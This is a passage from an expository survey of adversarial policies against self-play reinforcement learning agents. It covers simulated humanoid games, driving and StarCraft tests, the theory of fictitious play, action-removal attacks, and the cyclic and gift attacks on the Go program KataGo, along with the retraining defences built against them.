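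The first copy lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The second kept more of it, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on features of its opponent that are useful in normal play but easy for an attacker to manipulate. If so, a runner that stops relying on them should be harder to attack but somewhat worse in normal play, as the second copy was.

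They then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had, and they also beat the original runner, but they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining seems to have protected the runner from attacks that confuse it, at least those a new attacker could find with the same training, but not from physical interference. This gave Gleave and colleagues hope that repeated retraining could protect against a wider range of attackers.

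Retraining can reduce performance without an attack much more than it did here. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a team in a StarCraft II battle won 95% of its games without an attack and none under attack. After retraining against the attackers, it won 80% under attack but only 35% without one.

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same sequence to driving. A car first learns among vehicles that follow simple rules. A surrounding car then learns to make it fail, and the first car retrains among such adversaries. The final evaluation uses the adversaries from this retraining, so success in it is weak evidence of how the car would do against new ones, as the tripping attackers show.

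### Stronger attackers, and traffic

A reward for winning gives an attacker little guidance about how to win. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to write more detailed rewards for each victim. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o generated four reward formulas, the researchers trained an attacker with each, and GPT-4o selected the most successful as the basis for the next round. The researchers then trained the attacker further to cause small changes in the victim's observations and large changes in its actions, at moments when a wrong action would harm the victim most. The table shows how often attackers won.

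| Game | Reward for winning only | Tailored reward | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 87% | 91% |
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 60% | 65% |

Most of the improvement came from the tailored reward. In sumo, it rewarded staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, all of which any good wrestler does. The higher win rate may therefore come from better wrestling rather than from confusing the victim. The further training, which aimed more directly at what the victim sees, added only 4 or 5 points.

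Jiang and colleagues ran the same comparison on three highway tasks. Their full method made the victim fail in 54% to 60% of episodes, compared with 27% to 33% for the simple reward. In a separate test, the victims failed 39% to 43% of the time when nobody interfered with their actions. If the other cars were driving normally in that test, the full method raised the failure rate by only 13 to 17 percentage points.

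Driving policies can also have trouble with cars that aren't trying to harm them. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested a self-play policy on 1,000 difficult scenarios from recorded traffic. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a scenario counts as zero if the policy's car causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. The policy scored 59.5 among cars driven by its own kind of policy, 46.7 among rule-based cars and 38.8 among cars that replayed recorded human driving. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to its training opponents.

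Part of that drop probably occurs because replayed cars don't react to the car being tested, which makes them harder to drive among. A simple rule-based planner, which had no training opponents to overfit to, fell by a slightly larger proportion, from 20.5 among the self-play cars to 12.1 among the replayed ones.

*CounterPlay* (2026) gives examples of failures in such traffic. After 100 billion steps of self-play, a driving policy nearly stopped in one scenario and barely moved before a right turn in another, until time ran out. This resembled the freezing of the robots in Lim and Soh's simulation, although no adversary had searched for it here.

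Peng and colleagues trained adversaries to act as bystanders in traffic, with no part in the victims' task. The adversaries' reward rises when the victims suffer damage or delay. On a simulated highway, three such cars cut the victims' success rate from 100% to 12%, and at an intersection three cars cut it from 72% to 28%. Bystander units in StarCraft battles were about as effective. A bystander car can still block the road or cause a crash, so these results don't show how much of the drop in success came from what the victims saw.

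In the same study, Peng and colleagues ran a small test of whether CAMP, a noise-based defence against altered observations, also helps victims against other agents. In a StarCraft duel between single soldiers, the victim's win rate under attack was 4% without CAMP and 6% with it. At the intersection, the success rate under attack rose from 28% to 44% with CAMP, but success without an attack also rose, from 72% to 82%, so some of the gain may reflect better driving in general. This test is the closest so far to the missing experiment with hardened runners, but it uses bystanders instead of opponents, and it would be more convincing with a check that these victims could withstand altered observations.

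## What self-play promises and where it falls short

The humanoid victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked all learned by self-play, as did KataGo and AlphaZero. Developers had good reasons to expect self-play to produce robust agents, and a theorem from 1951 seems to support that expectation. But the theorem applies to an idealised procedure, and deep reinforcement learning departs from it in several ways.

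### The case for self-play

An agent that practises against a fixed opponent learns to beat it and then has little left to learn. In self-play the opponent improves along with the agent, so the games stay close and the agent keeps learning. The opponent also earns reward by exploiting the agent's weaknesses. When it finds one, the agent starts losing, and training adjusts the agent's policy until the exploit stops working.

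Wang and colleagues therefore expected self-play to have removed the easily discovered exploits, and they chose KataGo as a target because they thought it would be unusually hard to beat. They also compare self-play to training an image classifier on altered images, which makes classifiers somewhat more robust but takes a lot of computation.

### Replying to the latest opponent or to all of them

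Whether self-play makes an agent less exploitable depends on which opponents it trains against, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose each new version of an agent is the best response to the version before it. The first always plays rock, the second paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, so a developer who compared only neighbouring versions would see what looks like constant progress. But every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, no matter how long training continues.

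In fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, each player replies to the average of all the opponent's past moves instead of to the latest one. The table shows two players who both start with rock and choose between equally good moves in the order rock, paper, scissors, so they always make the same move.

| Round | Move | Rock, paper, scissors played so far | Exploitability of the average |
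|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 3, 1 | 2/5 |
| 9 | scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2/9 |
| 16 | rock | 8, 3, 5 | 3/16 |
| 25 | paper | 8, 12, 5 | 4/25 |
| 36 | scissors | 8, 12, 16 | 1/9 |

After round 4, for example, the average is one quarter rock and three quarters paper. An opponent who always plays scissors wins three rounds in four against it and loses the other, averaging +1/2 per round. The players still repeat the same cycle, staying on each move for longer and longer, but the average spirals in towards one third for each move.

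Yuanhao Wang (2025) gives exact counts for this process in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. After 9k² rounds, the players have used the three moves 3k² − 2k, 3k² and 3k² + 2k times, so the exploitability of their average strategy is 2/(9k). After 900 rounds, the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and the exploitability is about 0.022. Halving the exploitability takes four times as many rounds.

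Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this works in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. As Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, state the result, the exploitability of both players' average strategies goes to zero. Her proof also implies a limit on how long this takes, but a very weak one. If the players have m and n options, the sum of their exploitabilities after t rounds is at most a constant times

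t^(−1/(m + n − 2))

With ten options each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving this limit takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is always about as fast as in rock-paper-scissors. Yuanhao Wang disproved this with a game of ten options per player in which halving the exploitability takes about eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono then showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) that there is no fixed limit to how slow it can be. In one of their games, which has 76 options per player, halving the exploitability takes about 256 times as many rounds. They built these games to be slow, and nobody knows in general in which games fictitious play is fast.

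Some of the slowness comes from overshooting, as when the players above choose paper a third time. Cloud and colleagues reduce this overshooting by having each player work out the opponent's next reply in advance and respond to an average that includes it. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability is then at most 2/t after t rounds. The limit is about 0.0044 after 450 rounds, which take as many best-response calculations as 900 rounds of ordinary fictitious play.

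### Conditions that deep self-play does not meet

Robinson's theorem is about the average of all versions, but developers usually deploy the last one. In the example above, the latest version after 900 rounds still plays a single move and has an exploitability of 1. To get the benefit of the theorem, a developer would have to store every version and draw one at random for each game, or train a network to imitate the mixture. Many systems also depart from the theorem by practising against the latest version only. The humanoids practised against randomly chosen older versions, which is closer to fictitious play, but each humanoid was still a single network from one point in training.

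The theorem also assumes exact best responses, whereas a step of deep reinforcement learning only changes the policy slightly in a direction that seems to raise its reward. The responses may not have to be exact. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes a weakened form of fictitious play that uses approximate best responses, provided they keep getting better, but neural network training doesn't guarantee that they will.

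In a game with many moves, an "option" in the theorem is a complete plan for every position that could arise. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of different plans for noughts and crosses at more than 10⁵⁶⁷. An exact best response is the best of all these plans. A trained agent learns only from the games it plays, and no feasible number of games would bring the theorem's limit on exploitability down to a useful level for Go.

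Finally, the theorem requires the game to be zero-sum. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges to an equilibrium, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). Drivers share an interest in avoiding crashes, so the theorem does not apply to driving policies trained by self-play, such as the one Distelzweig and colleagues tested.

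Versions of fictitious play that use neural networks for the replies and the average meet more of these conditions than plain self-play does.

### Three ways to end up exploitable

Plain self-play may cycle, as in the example where each version responds only to the previous one. Each change improves play against the current opponent but reopens a weakness that an earlier version had closed.

Self-play may also settle on a policy that no small change improves, even though a large change would. Imagine a fencing game in which each player may use a feint and a lunge. Using both earns 1 point, using only one of them costs 1 point, and using neither earns nothing. The score is the player's points minus the opponent's. If an agent feints with probability x and, independently, lunges with probability y, its expected points are

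xy − x(1 − y) − y(1 − x) = 3xy − x − y

Feinting slightly more often helps only if y is above 1/3, and lunging slightly more often helps only if x is above 1/3. An agent that starts with both probabilities below 1/3 therefore learns to do neither, and so does its opponent. This game has no cycles, and all the later self-play games end in a tie. But an opponent who both feints and lunges beats the agent by a point every time, so the agent's exploitability is 1.

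The remaining cause is that self-play may never reach the positions an odd opponent would create. Developers usually add some randomness to the agent's moves during training so that it explores, but this rarely produces a long, consistent plan. If the agent makes a particular kind of strange move 1% of the time, it will make twenty in a row with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, whereas an opponent can make them deliberately in every game. The agent may still respond sensibly in positions it has never seen, as the humanoids usually did against random opponents, but training has not tested whether it will.

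These causes need different remedies. The table lists the test results expected from each, to help tell them apart.

| Test | Cycling | No small change helps | Unvisited positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play saved versions against each other | Later versions lose to some earlier ones | Late versions draw level | Later versions usually win |
| Try one attacker on several late versions | It beats some and loses to others | It beats them all | It beats most of them |
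| Repeat self-play from other random starts | Each run keeps changing | Some runs end much stronger | Runs end about equally strong |
| Start training games just before the agent's mistakes | The weakness goes, then returns | Little changes | The weakness shrinks |

Real failures may have more than one cause. In You Shall Not Pass, self-play did not produce a blocker that beats the runner by dropping to the ground, as the later attacker did. The blocker may have settled on ordinary blocking, or the runner may have changed too often for the blocker to discover the trick. Either way, because the blocker didn't find this attack, the runner had no practice against a blocker on the ground.

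### Do games become more transitive as players improve?

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that in most games people enjoy, cycles are common only among weaker players. If so, cycles would pose little threat to a strong agent. They picture the set of all strategies as a spinning top, where height is general skill and width is the amount of non-transitivity at that level. The shape is widest in the middle and narrows towards the best players.

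"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves part of this claim. In Go, two players can use their early moves to identify themselves, then play to win or lose according to a list agreed in advance. With a suitable list, this produces a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. But players who lose deliberately are weak, so the proof shows only that long cycles exist among players of intermediate skill.

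The evidence that the top narrows is experimental. For board games such as Connect Four, Hex and very small versions of Go, Czarnecki and colleagues assembled about 1,000 computer players of widely varying skill, including some that tried to lose. They computed a Nash equilibrium for a contest in which each side picks one of these players. The players that the equilibrium uses form the first cluster, and removing them and repeating the calculation gives each further cluster. A large cluster means that many players of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The clusters were largest at middling skill and small near the top. In Blotto, where players divide troops between several battlefields, the clusters instead kept growing with skill.

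Evidence from human play also supports the hypothesis. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) analyzed more than a billion online games and found that non-transitivity peaked among players rated 1300 to 1700 and declined above that. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The hypothesis also fits the success of self-play, which could hardly have produced superhuman chess and Go programs if it had kept cycling through strategies without improving.

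The hypothesis must be true at the very top, because a player with zero exploitability never loses on average and so cannot be part of a cycle. The dispute is about players who are very strong but not perfect. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained is a clear counterexample at that level, since it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves mention that human players found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

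The measurements could easily miss cases like these. Sanjaya and colleagues treated each band of ratings as one strategy, so a weakness specific to one player disappears in the average. If their data had no games between two bands, they filled in the result predicted by the players' ratings, and such predictions are always transitive. This may explain some of the narrowing at the extremes, where games are scarcer. The computer players in the board-game experiments were search programs with different settings, and none had trained to beat one particular opponent.

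Adding a single attacker can change how the clustering method groups the other players, even if they play exactly as before. If an amateur always loses to KataGo, the method puts KataGo in the first cluster and the amateur in the second. Suppose an attacker then joins that wins 97% of its games against KataGo and always loses to the amateur. The three players form a cycle, and the equilibrium uses each of them about a third of the time, so the method puts all three in the same cluster.

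Czarnecki and colleagues may well be right about the opponents that a strong player normally meets, which matters for predicting tournament results or choosing training partners. But a Go program that won every normal tournament might still resign after one bizarre sequence of moves, and a beginner who knew that sequence could beat it every time.

### Taking away some of the agent's actions

Even if self-play reached an exact equilibrium, the agent would have practised only the game as its developers set it up. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an attacker who changes the game by removing some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses. The attacker controls the environment rather than a player, and the victim's observations stay accurate. A broken motor or a withdrawn software function could have the same effect on a deployed agent.

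Kujur trained agents by self-play, mostly in versions of Leduc poker with more and more card ranks. An attacker could remove one action at a decision point, but always left at least one. Training alternated between 500 games in which the agent practiced with actions missing and one update of the attacker, which learned where removal would hurt the agent most. The table shows the average result per hand for DQN agents.

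| Decision points | All actions available | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

In the largest game, learned removal did 4.8 times as much damage to the agent as random removal, compared with 2.2 times in the smallest. Most of this increase came from random removal becoming less harmful, though Kujur presents it as a growing advantage for the attacker. In a separate test on the smallest game, learned removal still did more than twice as much damage when both methods affected the same number of decision points.

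The attack also worked in a chase on a five-by-five grid, where the agent had to reach a goal before a pursuer caught it. The agent's average result fell from +0.70 to +0.04 when actions were removed at random, and to −0.58 when the attacker learned which to remove. Always removing the "up" action did no harm, because the agent found another route.

More self-play did not help. In the smallest Leduc game, a normally trained agent that used a simpler learning algorithm scored −0.58 when some of its actions were first removed. After further training without those actions it scored −2.65, and an agent trained without them from the start scored −2.71. This is probably because the opponent was also learning and found out how to exploit an agent with fewer choices, but the direct evidence is weak. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game, agents lost 0.98 per hand against an opponent that kept learning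 and 0.84 against a fixed one, a difference well within the margin of error.

Kujur also tried removing actions at random during training as a defence. This improved one result from −2.45 to −1.82, but the margins of error overlap. Training on a fixed collection of random removals did not help.

Kujur's results show that self-play agents lose heavily when an attacker chooses which actions to remove, but even a perfect player would suffer some of that loss. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who can't play paper does best by playing rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third, which guarantees −1/3 per round. A player who splits its choices equally between rock and scissors guarantees only −1/2. Two thirds of that player's loss is therefore unavoidable, and only the remaining 1/6 of a point is exploitability in the new game. Kujur does not report minimax values for the poker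 games with actions removed, so it is unclear how much of the loss in those games a better agent could have avoided.

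## Go programs facing altered boards and hostile opponents

Researchers have attacked the Go program KataGo both by altering the positions it has to judge and by training opponents to beat it. Unlike the simulated robots, KataGo is far better at its task than any person. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked human. Shin asked for a two-stone head start because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as he told Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He won the series 2–1 but said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

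### How KataGo chooses a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts the points it occupies or surrounds.

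Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by self-play and uses a neural network to guide a tree search. The network takes in the board and the last few moves, and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. At each position in the tree where it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

Q(c) + k · p(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

Here Q(c) is the average predicted result after move c, p(c) is the network's probability for c, n(c) is the number of visits to c, N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and k is a constant. KataGo then usually plays the move with the most visits.

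The second term in the formula makes the search try neglected moves eventually, but this can take a long time. Suppose k is 1, the network strongly favours one move, and another move looks 0.05 worse. The search first tries the other move after about 160 visits if the network gives it a probability of 1%, and after about 4,300 if the probability is 0.1%. Even then, the search relies on the network to evaluate the positions that follow, so it can miss a danger that those evaluations don't reflect.

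### Adding pointless stones

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues added one or two stones to positions from recorded games without changing who was winning. In one position, Black can kill a group of white stones with a single move. After the researchers added one black and one white stone elsewhere, KataGo with 50 visits rescued four of its own stones instead, a mistake that an amateur can recognise.

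A small alteration to an image barely changes the pixels, but a single stone can decide a game of Go. Lan and colleagues therefore defined the perturbation set B(s) differently, using KataGo with 800 visits to estimate winning chances. An altered board belongs to B(s) if the same player is to move, that player's estimated winning chances change by at most 10 percentage points, and each added stone is worth no more than a pass. The attack succeeds if the program plays well on the original board but chooses a move on the altered one that lowers its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points.

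The test works much like an observation attack, even though the added stones change the state of the game as well as what the program observes. The good move on the original board must remain good on the altered one, so a program that ignored the added stones would still play well.

Lan and colleagues tested four programs on 99 games. Without search, KataGo chose a losing move on at least one altered board from 92% of the games when they added two stones, and from 70% when they added one. The other three programs failed in 96% or 97% of games with two stones. Failures on individual boards are much rarer than these percentages suggest, because the attack on KataGo queried its network about 128,000 times per game on average, and one bad move anywhere in a game counted as a success.

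Search made the attack harder. On 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had played against itself, KataGo with 50 visits chose a losing move in 68% of games with two added stones and 21% with one. (The paper's summary gives 58%, which in the detailed results is the rate at which KataGo misjudged the winner.) Because KataGo with more visits judged the moves, the method mainly finds mistakes that further search would correct. Search also made the mistakes less obvious, as three amateurs recognised all the losing moves they checked from programs without search but only 70% of those from programs with it.

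Many of the failures came from KataGo's reliance on the latest move. In the example above, White had just played near the important spot, but the added stones made that move look older. When Lan and colleagues presented White's move as the latest, even the network without search found the right reply. They then averaged the network's output over the true order of moves and an altered order. On the same 19 games, this lowered the attack's success rate against the network without search from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

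Wang and colleagues object that the altered boards are unrealistic. To keep the same player to move, an attacker has to insert one move by each side, so the record shows KataGo just having played a pointless stone or passed, which it is unlikely to have done. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would also have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. The objection seems right about what a real opponent could do. The effect of move order supports it, since part of the weakness depends on a false history. Altered boards are still useful for finding positions that the network evaluates wrongly, but Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into them.

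### Training an opponent against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker to reach such positions through play. It starts from an empty board and can only place stones or pass. It may run the victim's network on any position but cannot see the weights, so its access lies between white-box and black-box. The training closely resembles the approximate best response method of Timbers and colleagues. The victim is frozen, and the attacker's search uses the victim's network to predict the victim's moves. As the attacker improves, it faces later versions of KataGo and victims that use more search visits. The attacker's network starts with random weights, which encourages it to find odd strategies instead of simply becoming a better Go player. It trains only on the attacker's moves, so that it learns to beat the victim rather than imitate it.

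The attacker loses nearly all its early games, but it still learns from them because KataGo's training method also teaches the network to predict details such as which player will own each point. The attacker's search models the victim as playing without search. This underestimates the victim's strength, but simulating the victim's full search would multiply the computation by the victim's number of visits.

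The first successful attacker exploited the way games end. It secures one corner of the board and leaves a few stones scattered through the large area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes, and the attacker then passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer rules used in these matches, an area that still contains enemy stones scores for neither player unless the stones around it are already provably safe. KataGo therefore gets no points for most of its area, and the attacker wins with the points from its corner. This attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

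Lan and colleagues dismissed an early version of this result because human players would agree to remove the hopeless stones before counting, and KataGo would then win. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under variants of the rules used in the attack, and that they had set it to play by those rules with its options for human-style play switched off. KataGo therefore did make a losing move in the game it was playing, but the attack reveals little about its understanding of Go.

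The weakness was also easy to fix with a rule that stops KataGo from passing until all its legal moves are inside its own secure territory. After Wang and colleagues added this rule, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo's ordinary strength hardly changed. The researchers then repeated the training against the patched version and obtained a different attack that the criticism about scoring doesn't apply to.

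### Capturing a ring

The new attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones join up into a large ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties until it can capture the whole ring. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it usually doesn't detect the danger. For most of the game its network estimates its winning chance at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

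This cyclic attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at that level is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched version, the attacker won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. With so few games, the true win rate at ten million could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, and training it took only a fraction of the computation used to train KataGo.

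| | Added stones | Cyclic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls | one or two extra stones on a recorded board | every move of one player |
| Success means | at least one losing move by KataGo | winning the game |
| Most search KataGo had | 50 visits | 10 million visits |
| Success rate at that level | 68% of 19 games | 72% of 50 games |

The success rates in the table are similar, but the cyclic attacker's is much more impressive because it had to win whole games through its own moves, against a program with 200,000 times as much search.

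To see where KataGo goes wrong, Wang and colleagues compared its network's activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activity differed clearly in a few channels of layer 26, but earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. Mostly the same channels had changed in a later version trained on cyclic positions. The error therefore seems to involve the ring itself, although this analysis doesn't explain how the network misjudges it.

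### Other programs and human players

The cyclic attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. It was at a disadvantage because its search still modeled the opponent as moving like KataGo.

People can use the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on Wang's team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would almost always be enough for a human professional to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt, a closed program made by Tencent.

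Pelrine's and Shin's results show how much depends on the way a person plays. Shin needed a two-stone head start. The Korea Times reports that in his deciding win he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting. Pelrine beat KataGo while giving it nine stones. They played different versions several years apart, so the results don't show exactly how much the trick helps.

Pelrine's success also shows that more people could carry out such an attack. Training the attacker required thousands of days of computation on a graphics chip and unrestricted use of KataGo's network. Once the attacker's games were public, a good player could learn the method and use it against programs whose workings are secret.

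### KataGo's training on cyclic positions

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed the program's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo network using 32 visits. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the network won 94.1% of its games against this attacker even without search.

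Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, which took the equivalent of about 1,155 days on one V100 graphics chip. The attacker won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but set them up slightly differently.

Tseng and colleagues then tested two newer networks. Against the one from December 2023, another retrained cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The attacker built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had blocked other versions of the attack.

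They also found a weakness unrelated to rings by starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to use them. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently to capture one back. But the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and the delay saves a group that KataGo had treated as dead. KataGo makes this mistake although its network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids. The gift attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

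In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic attacker won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a third attacker, which builds a larger, longer ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

| KataGo network | Training on cyclic positions | Attacker's wins, 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins, more visits |
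|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Each of the lower three rows has a different attacker, so they don't show that KataGo became easier to beat as it trained. The attacker that built the larger rings also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker trained against that network did. The earlier attacker had probably settled on an unusually narrow version of the attack.

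Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks gave similar results. With the narrow version, he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at only 512 visits. With the larger ring, he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's main aim was to keep KataGo strong in normal games. Tseng and colleagues used a more intensive defence, with nine rounds of alternating training that started from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

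With 256 visits, each victim soon beat the attacker it had practised against in more than 95% of games. With at least 16 visits, the victims also generally beat the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because their training data still included the old games, but they rarely won every game.

The final attacker won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The original attacker had won 97% against the original victim at 4,096 visits, so the training gave some protection. The training also reduced the program's ordinary strength, though the final victim was still superhuman. It lost 66% of its games against the June 2022 network from which it had started, when both had 4,096 visits.

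All nine attackers captured rings, but they differed mainly in where they built the rings and in the size and shape of the group inside. Some made a large inner group, some made a small one, and the last tended to make a compact diamond. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against them all, but the victims had to learn each variation almost separately.

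Tseng and colleagues also trained two new attackers directly against the final victim, skipping the intermediate ones. One, which starts its games by passing several times, won 91% of games when the victim used 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. The other's win rate fell just as sharply. The final attacker from the nine rounds did much better at high visits, although it too had trained only against victims using 512 visits or fewer. Results at low visits therefore did not predict which attack would still work when the victim searched longer.

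### Changing the network

The programs that had lost to cyclic attacks probably all used convolutional networks, although the makers of some have not published their designs. Each layer of such a network combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a long ring has to pass through many layers. Wu suggested that the network might learn a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. A vision transformer, another type of network, can compare distant parts of the board directly.

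Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer to play Go entirely by self-play. With 65,536 visits it played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other largely because it misplayed a notoriously difficult opening.

The transformer had the same weakness. The original cyclic attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer, and found this the easiest of the attacks he tried on the defended networks.

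Tseng and colleagues showed how specific the error is with a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning because White's stones formed a vulnerable ring. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the transformer's estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it also judged the original position correctly.

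These results rule out convolutional networks as the only cause. A deeper transformer might do better, since this one had only 16 layers, but it also lost often on 13-by-13 boards, where fewer layers should be enough to cover the whole position. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. According to Tseng and colleagues, this design resisted cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable.

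The other main suspected cause is self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an agent that trains only against itself may explore too little and get stuck with a poor way of judging groups. The transformer's vulnerability appeared early in training and did not fade as the transformer became stronger. This is evidence against cycling, in which a weakness would come and go, and fits better with the idea that self-play rarely reaches positions where a ring is in danger. However, KataGo still failed after practising from many such positions, so a lack of exposure cannot be the whole explanation.

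### Search as a defence

More search makes all of these attacks less successful, but how much it helps depends on how many moves separate the victim's mistake from the damage. In the gift attack, the gap is only a few moves, so the victim's search finds the trap if it has enough visits, and the attacker's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, and the search has to follow the right line until then while the network keeps predicting an easy win.

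Increasing the number of visits until KataGo stops losing quickly becomes impractical. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the original attacker still won most of its games.

The attackers depend much less on search. Against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, the original cyclic attacker did best with 128 to 600 visits. Tseng and colleagues also checked whether three of their attackers won only because they had 600 visits to their victims' 512. With 64 visits, those attackers still won 55% to 91% of their games, and with no search they won 13% to 29%.

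### What attack and defence cost

Stopping a known attacker takes little compute, and most of the compute for this defence went on finding attacks to defend against. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The ratio depends partly on when Tseng and colleagues chose to stop each run. It also includes the ninth attacker, which no victim trained against. Without that attacker, the ratio is about 15.

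A real attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the developer has to find and remove all of them. KataGo therefore remained vulnerable even though each known attack took little effort to fix. An automatic method that efficiently found varied attacks would help the developer more than a faster way to train the programs being attacked.

It is less clear whether defence makes new attacks require more computation. Wang and colleagues found that their attacker needed more computation for each gain in win rate against the May 2023 network than against the original. They think much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical. But the computation used to train later attackers did not rise steadily. All three started from earlier attackers, and their further training took about 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days. The last run, which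 used the least computation, produced the attacker with the highest win rates.

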